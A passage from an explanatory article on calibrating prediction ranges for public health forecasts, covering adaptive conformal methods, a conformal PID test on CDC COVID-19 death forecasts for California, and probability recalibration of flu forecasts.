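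The bound also doesn't limit when the misses happen. A 10% miss rate allows about five misses a year, and all five can fall around the peak. A fast update can make this more likely. With $\gamma = 0.05$, 30 quiet weeks without a miss raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.25, so the flu season starts with a range only as wide as a 75% range. Four misses in a row are then needed to bring $\alpha_t$ back below 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the quiet weeks change $\alpha_t$ little, but ten misses in a row lower it only from 0.10 to 0.055. In both cases the widths come from past errors, and if the errors at this peak are larger than any in the record, only an infinite range would contain the outcome.

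Delay slows the reaction further. If a program forecasts four weeks ahead, it can respond to a miss only four weeks after making the forecast. El Halabi and Brandt show that the updates then split into four separate sequences, each with a quarter of the outcomes. This raises the bound from $181/T$ to about $724/T$.

A public health forecast usually contains several ranges, for example at 50%, 80% and 95%. If the program adjusts each range separately, the 80% range can fall partly outside the 95% range. Li and Rodríguez (2024), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, note that the CDC does not accept such forecasts, and in their experiments some adaptive methods never produced a valid forecast. Their neural network discourages such crossings during training and makes a further adjustment when it forecasts.

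### A test on COVID-19 deaths

In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) tried to correct the 80% ranges of the ensemble that the CDC used in its official communications. They used its four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022.

| | Original ensemble | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
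| Coverage in ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave | 20% | 70% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width of the range, in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The original ensemble meets the long-run coverage target of 80%, with actual coverage of 82%. Yet it missed eight times in ten weeks of the winter wave because it kept forecasting too few deaths. The correction reduced this to three misses, which seems better for a hospital even though the ranges became 37% wider on average and overall coverage moved further from the target.

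Most of the improvement probably comes from the "scorecaster", a second model that predicts the ensemble's next errors from recent forecasts, cases and deaths in all 50 states. The guarantee comes from a different part of the method, which widens the range after misses and keeps a running total of them. The winter wave reached most states at about the same time, and Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that errors elsewhere helped to correct the forecasts for California. They found similar improvements for New York and Texas. The long-run guarantee would hold even with a useless scorecaster, but they warn that a badly chosen one can make the ranges less stable. They prove nothing about individual weeks because, as they explain, without assumptions about the data only infinitely wide ranges could ensure coverage at every step.

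### Recalibrating the probabilities of flu forecasts

Probability recalibration corrects a forecaster's whole distribution at once. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a forecast gives to values up to $y$. From past forecasts, Rumack and colleagues estimate a function $G(p)$, the share of outcomes that fell at or below the point where the forecast's cumulative probability was $p$. The corrected forecast is

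$$F^*(y) = G\big(F(y)\big)$$

If 25% of past outcomes fell below the points to which the forecaster had given only 10%, the corrected forecast gives them 25%.

They also prove how much this can gain. If $g$ is the density of the values $F(y)$ at the actual outcomes, the average log score rises by

$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,\ln g(p)\,dp$$

which is zero for a well-calibrated forecaster and positive for any other. Suppose that a forecaster is overconfident, and 75% of outcomes fall outside the middle half of the forecasts, where 50% should. If they are spread evenly within each part, $g$ is 1.5 in the outer half and 0.5 in the inner half. The gain is 0.13, and the corrected forecasts give the actual outcomes a typical probability 14% higher than before.

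This result assumes that the forecaster keeps making the same kind of errors, but flu forecasters' errors change during a season. Many expect too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low before the peak and too high after it. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected each forecast using only forecasts from within three weeks of the same date in other seasons. They combined a flexible correction curve, a simpler one with two parameters, and no correction at all. Including the uncorrected forecast limits the damage when the curves fit the past too closely.

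Over nine seasons, the combination improved the forecasts one to four weeks ahead for almost all 27 forecasters. The average gain was about the same as from forecasting one week less far ahead. After correction, all but two forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated, and those two had originally done worse than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability. When Rumack and colleagues corrected an ensemble of the 27, the gain was about the same as from forecasting two days less far ahead. Correcting the ensemble worked better than correcting its members first, because an average of well-calibrated forecasts is usually not well calibrated.

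The results were weaker for forecasts of the flu season's start, peak timing and peak height, which improved for only about three quarters of the forecasters. Once a peak has passed, forecasts of it are almost certain and correct, which the method treats as a sign of too little confidence. It may then wrongly make forecasts from before the peak more confident.

The test was also easier than live forecasting because it used eight training seasons, whereas a forecaster at the start of the 2012–13 season would have had only two. On average, the simple curve helped with two training seasons, while the flexible one needed four.

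This kind of correction can still be used with weekly refitting, because the procedure has to stay the same but the coefficients don't. If a team changes its procedure, it can run the new version on past seasons and train the correction on those forecasts. A change in the pattern of errors is harder to handle. With only a few seasons on record, a team may not notice the change, and the correction can then make the forecasts worse.
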